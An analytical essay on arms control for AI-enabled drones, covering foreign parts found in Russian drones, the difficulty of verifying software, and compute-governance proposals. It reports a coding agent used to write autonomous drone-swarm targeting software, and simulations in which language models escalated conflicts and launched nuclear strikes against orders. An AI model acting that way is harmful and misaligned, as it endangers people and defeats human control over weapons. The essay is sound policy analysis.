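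Drone hardware is easier to control than software in one respect, because an attack drone destroys its own electronics when it hits. Russia made nearly 3,000 Geran drones, its version of the Iranian Shahed, each month in 2025, according to The Kyiv Independent. An army that uses drones at this rate has to keep buying parts, so governments get repeated chances to stop deliveries.

### The parts of a small attack drone

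The table takes a generic small attack drone and lists a control that could apply to each part.

| Part | Control that could apply | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe | Export licences for complete drones | Small drones fall below the missile regime's thresholds, and many workshops can make a frame |
| Motors | Licences for drone engines; end-use controls on ordinary motors | Model aircraft use similar motors, and a middleman can hide the customer |
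| Camera | Licences for many thermal cameras | Ordinary daylight cameras are everywhere |
| Commercial computing board | Restrictions on sales to Russia; end-use controls elsewhere | Resellers in other countries |
| Open vision model | The developer's licence terms | Published files are generally outside US export rules, and nobody can recall the copies |
| Targeting code | Arms-export rules on weapon software and on helping foreigners with weapons | Local programmers can write it, so nothing has to cross a border |
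| Explosive | Arms licences, police permits and guarded storage | Armies have their own, and armed groups can steal it |

The V2U, a Russian attack drone that Ukrainian intelligence examined in 2025, contained ordinary commercial parts. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* lists a Sony image sensor, a relay from an Irish company and other components, most of them Chinese. The main computer was a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia board for robots, which iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* describes as a $249 module for developers and students.

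Governments could apply end-use controls to every physical part in the table if they knew who the customer was. But each seller sees only its own order, which looks harmless. A shop that sells a camera, for example, does not know that the same customer bought a computing board elsewhere.

Explosives are the easiest part of an armed autonomous drone to police because few civilians have a lawful use for them. Controls on explosives might reduce the number of attacks, but they apply to autonomous drones and other bombs alike, so governments can't use them to enforce a rule about whether a person or software chooses the target.

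Such a rule would matter most for the targeting code, which turns the tracker's output into a decision to attack. DroneXL, a drone news site, reports that Anthropic disclosed a case in which a freelance Russian team used the company's coding agent to write software for a swarm of attack drones that picks targets, including people, with no human veto. A company can close an account when it detects such work, but the team could then switch to a downloaded model on its own computers, perhaps with worse results.

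### Western parts in Russian drones

The United States and the EU restricted microchip exports to Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. On 12 August 2026 Ukraine brought down a Geran-4, a new jet-powered drone, in the Kyiv region. According to a Ukrainian intelligence report described in *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (Yurchenko, 2026), the wreckage held nearly 100 non-Russian components, most of them attributed to American companies. Twelve had production dates, seven from 2026, three from 2025 and two from 2024, so Russia was still obtaining parts made after the restrictions began. One microcontroller, attributed to the European company STMicroelectronics, dated from February 2026 and had passed through a plant in Malaysia.

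Another new weapon contains 93 foreign components, 52 of them American, according to Mukhina's *Russia’s new mini cruise missile is packed with American technology* (2026). Moving production of Geran-2 drones to Russia did not make them less dependent on imports. Geran-2 drones from the large factory at Alabuga contain 294 foreign components, compared with 112 in earlier ones from a plant called Kupol, according to IO+'s *European tech supply chain loopholes are powering Russian drones* (2026).

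Most of these figures come from Ukrainian military intelligence, which has an interest in stricter sanctions, and chip markings can be forged. But outsiders can check photographs and date codes. Yurchenko and partner newsrooms sent pictures to three manufacturers. STMicroelectronics and Vishay replied that they no longer operate in or ship to Russia, but neither explained the parts in the pictures. CTS did not reply.

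Total counts of foreign components are less informative. By early August 2026, Ukraine had identified 5,816 foreign components in 202 Russian weapon systems, or about 29 per system, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine claims it found over 5,000 foreign-made components* (2026). In November, a Greek report, Τραφαλής (2026), in *Ουκρανία*, gave a total of more than 16,000. New finds are unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the two totals probably count different things.

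Ukrainian specialists also found an Nvidia Jetson board in Russia's new S-71 Monokhrom cruise missile. ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026) reports that Ukrainian intelligence thinks this "may indicate" that the missile uses AI. That caution is reasonable because such a board can also do ordinary image processing. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* reports that markings showed the processor was packaged as recently as October 2025.

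On 6 July 2026 a drone carrying an Nvidia computer killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to The Insider, Russian operators directed it to the station, but it used AI to select a target in the last stretch of its flight. Its developers reportedly trained the system to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded nearby. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) notes that Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia, but that buyers can get it through resale markets. The headline somewhat overstates the drone's independence, since people chose the place and probably the kind of target. The drone would probably still count as autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, because nobody selected the particular tank.

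The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan agreed on a common list of 50 categories of goods that Russia most needs for its weapons. Since March 2024, the EU has required exporters of some sensitive goods to include a ban on resale to Russia in their contracts with buyers in most other countries. In December 2024, American prosecutors charged an employee of the chipmaker Analog Devices and an Iranian businessman over technology in a drone that had killed three US soldiers in Jordan. The Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media reports in *Western-Made Parts in Russian Drones* that newly made Analog Devices components are still appearing in Russian drones.

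Investigators are trying to trace parts through the supply chain. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Novel Russian jet-powered drones rely on Chinese, Taiwanese, U.S. components* (2026) reports that Ukraine records the serial numbers of components from downed jet-powered drones. A manufacturer can use a serial number to find the first buyer, but a date code on a cheap chip shows only when the factory made it. UNN's *Европейские компоненты в российском оружии* (2026) reports that the European Commission has urged member states to investigate how Lithuanian SIM cards got into Russian drones. A mobile operator can switch off a SIM card once it knows the number.

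As with arms embargoes, known leaks do not show how much the controls stop. There is some evidence that the controls make it harder for Russia to buy parts. Shumlianskyi (2026), in *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology*, writes that smuggling schemes complicate Russia's logistics and raise its costs. Russia has responded by replacing Western parts with Chinese ones, which made up 65% of the foreign electronics by May 2026. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update, July 25, 2025* (2025) described a Russian reconnaissance and decoy drone with only Chinese components.

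Western controls matter less each time Russia finds an adequate Chinese substitute. But Russia still goes to the trouble of importing Jetson boards, which suggests it has not yet found an equally good replacement for some uses.

### Two identical drones with different software

Suppose a treaty allows drones that attack only a vehicle an operator has chosen, and bans drones that search for people. An inspector could find two drones with the same airframe, camera and computing board, even though only one is legal. The owner of the legal drone could also make it illegal by loading different software after the inspector leaves.

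Random sampling would not solve this. If an army has physically altered 100 of its 1,000 drones, an inspector who opens 50 at random has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one of the altered ones. But if the army can change the software on all 1,000 overnight, a clean inspection on Monday is little evidence that the drones comply on Tuesday.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked similar. The two missiles had different warhead arrangements, so inspectors could tell them apart by their neutron emissions. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at an American national laboratory, describe this case in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* and see no equivalent for AI. Researchers cannot yet read a neural network's weights well enough to give evidence that every expert would accept.

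**Development records.** Fujimoto and Benz suggest that states agree on which parts of a system to share with inspectors, such as weights, code, training data and logs, while protecting their secrets. Training data could show what a system was built to recognise. For example, 200,000 labelled pictures of soldiers would cast doubt on an army's claim that its tracker recognises only vehicles. Faking a consistent record of years of development is also harder than swapping one file.

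But a state could show inspectors one project and hide another. An honest state would also risk a rival obtaining the weights and using them to copy the tracker or work out how to fool it. A neutron reading of a missile reveals much less about how to defeat it.

A drone can keep an engagement log of what its camera saw, which target it selected and what the operator ordered. The draft US defence bill would require records of target selection, which would help an army investigate its own mistakes. They would be less convincing to a rival, because the army that holds the logs could edit them. Some logs may also be missing, since a one-way drone usually destroys its recorder and jamming may stop it from sending the log home. Immediately sending a digital fingerprint of each log to a neutral body would expose later changes, but it would not prove that the original was true or that the army had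 submitted every log.

Investigators can sometimes use wreckage in place of a log. Specialists who examined the remains of the 6 July drone helped establish how it had chosen its target. Investigators do not need the owner's permission for this kind of inspection, but they can do it only after the attack and only if enough of the electronics survive.

Confidence-building measures reduce suspicion between states without limiting any weapon. States might describe how they conduct Article 36 reviews, announce large tests, or set up a hotline for accidents. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2020 proposal by Michael Horowitz and others for more openness about military AI research. These measures are cheap and do not require handing over model weights. They would not expose a state that lies, but they could help if a drone crossed a border by mistake and the other side had to decide within minutes whether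 it was an attack.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 have never agreed on a formal verification system, which is a discouraging precedent for more ambitious controls. Fujimoto and Benz blame the mixture of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills, and the peaceful uses of most of the technology. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify. For now, records and logs look most useful between allies or inside one government, where the inspector has a right to return without warning.

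### Computing hardware as the point of control

If nobody can inspect the software reliably, governments could try to control the chips that run it. This might work mainly because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, whereas each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 worldwide (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). Training the largest models also takes expensive data centres that are hard to hide. Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identity in a registry and letting countries import such chips only if they regulate large training runs.

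In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) go further, proposing tamper-proof hardware limits that would block training runs above a certain size. The group, which includes the founder of the campaign PauseAI, accepts that some of the hardware mechanisms are not ready and that better algorithms would make any fixed limit obsolete. It suggests using tests of models' abilities to decide when to lower the limit.

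Gupta and Reddie think this approach wrongly treats a model's size as a measure of its danger. Their best evidence is from Ukraine, whose army uses models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. These models run on Jetson boards with roughly one-fourteenth the power of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip. Gupta and Reddie also say that Chinese companies trained leading models on chips that complied with American export rules.

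The evidence from Ukraine is strong for drones because it concerns systems in use. It does not refute Belfield, who writes only about the largest models and worries about cyber and biological weapons. Belfield also says the proposals would be much less attractive if computing power stopped driving progress or if developers could spread training across many sites. The Chinese example does more damage to Belfield's case, although those models still needed large numbers of data-centre chips.

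Gupta and Reddie also argue that computing thresholds are politically fragile because officials never defined the harm they wanted to prevent. Their examples are the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule and the December 2025 decision to let approved Chinese customers buy H200 chips, with the US government taking a share of the revenue. But a clear definition might not have prevented either decision. The United States changed how it applied the missile regime's payload and range limits when it wanted to sell drones, even though those limits are precise.

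Gupta and Reddie would count an AI system as weaponised if someone intentionally uses it to cause harm or gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or if it has the "objective immediate capability" to do so. Materially helping to cause such effects also counts. A crop-monitoring model would not qualify if it needed substantial retraining to find military targets.

This definition covers small models that fall below a computing threshold, but it may cover too many. Meta's SAM 3 could probably outline a tank without retraining, so it might count as weaponised even when a birdwatcher uses it. The half of the definition based on capability departs from the idea that controls should follow intended use. Gupta and Reddie include it because intent is hard to prove and becomes clear too late for prevention.

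Gupta and Reddie would have the government test what models can do on particular hardware. A cyber test, for example, would measure whether a model can write working attack programs, and a military test would measure how well it recognises targets when its sensors are damaged. If mid-range chips proved sufficient for these tasks, the Commerce Department would change its export thresholds. They admit that developers could optimise their models for the tests and that whoever runs the tests would gain influence. Their system is a proposal, so there is no record yet of how well it works.

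The results would also be difficult to apply to drones. The tests would presumably confirm that a cheap robotics board is enough, and the logical response would be to control such boards. American officials are considering this but have not decided which models to cover, if any, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Weighs New Export Controls on Nvidia's Jetson Robotics Chips* (2026). Customers who lost access would have to revise and retest their software, perhaps on slower Chinese boards. That could delay a drone programme, but it would also burden companies that make warehouse robots.

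Even data-centre chips are hard to track after the first sale. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Huang said Nvidia had complied with the rules and had developed software to help locate its chips, but that some customers and countries might not accept the software. He said of companies that rent out computing power that "the challenge of knowing your end users is a real problem".

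Senators are particularly concerned about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that has bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips since June 2024. It is reportedly under investigation for diverting chips to China, according to a letter from members of the Senate Banking Committee and other senators (2026). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using chips located outside China, in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

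Having few manufacturers therefore gives governments control of the first sale but much less control afterwards. Investigators at least have a chance of noticing purchases as large as Megaspeed's, which involved billions of dollars' worth of data-centre equipment. At $249 each, boards for 10,000 drones would cost about $2.5 million, nearly 2,000 times less, and a few pallets of them could look like a school's order.

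### The case for AI researchers leading arms control

Fujimoto and Benz suspect that computing power is a better guide to danger in military AI than in AI generally, and want researchers to test this. If they are right, states could monitor computing power as they monitor nuclear material. The small models used in Ukraine are evidence against the idea for drones, but it may still hold for command systems that use large language models to advise generals.

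Their evidence about such systems comes from simulations. In one experiment, researchers told five language models to act as national leaders, and all five escalated conflicts, occasionally with nuclear weapons. In a later experiment with 12 newer models, some launched simulated nuclear strikes against orders. These results are a good reason not to give such models authority over weapons, but they are weak evidence of how often a real system would fail, because the researchers wrote the scenarios and did not include a real army's safeguards.

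From this and from the history of nuclear treaties, Fujimoto and Benz conclude that AI researchers must take a leading role in arms control. Diplomats do need researchers to work out what an inspector could measure. But the nuclear analogy supports the conclusion less than it seems to. The neutron detectors were useful because Washington and Moscow had already agreed to let inspectors in, and Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that governments now look unwilling to open their military AI systems. Researchers could still build and test inspection tools before any agreement, starting with a way to show which software a drone is running without revealing how the software works.
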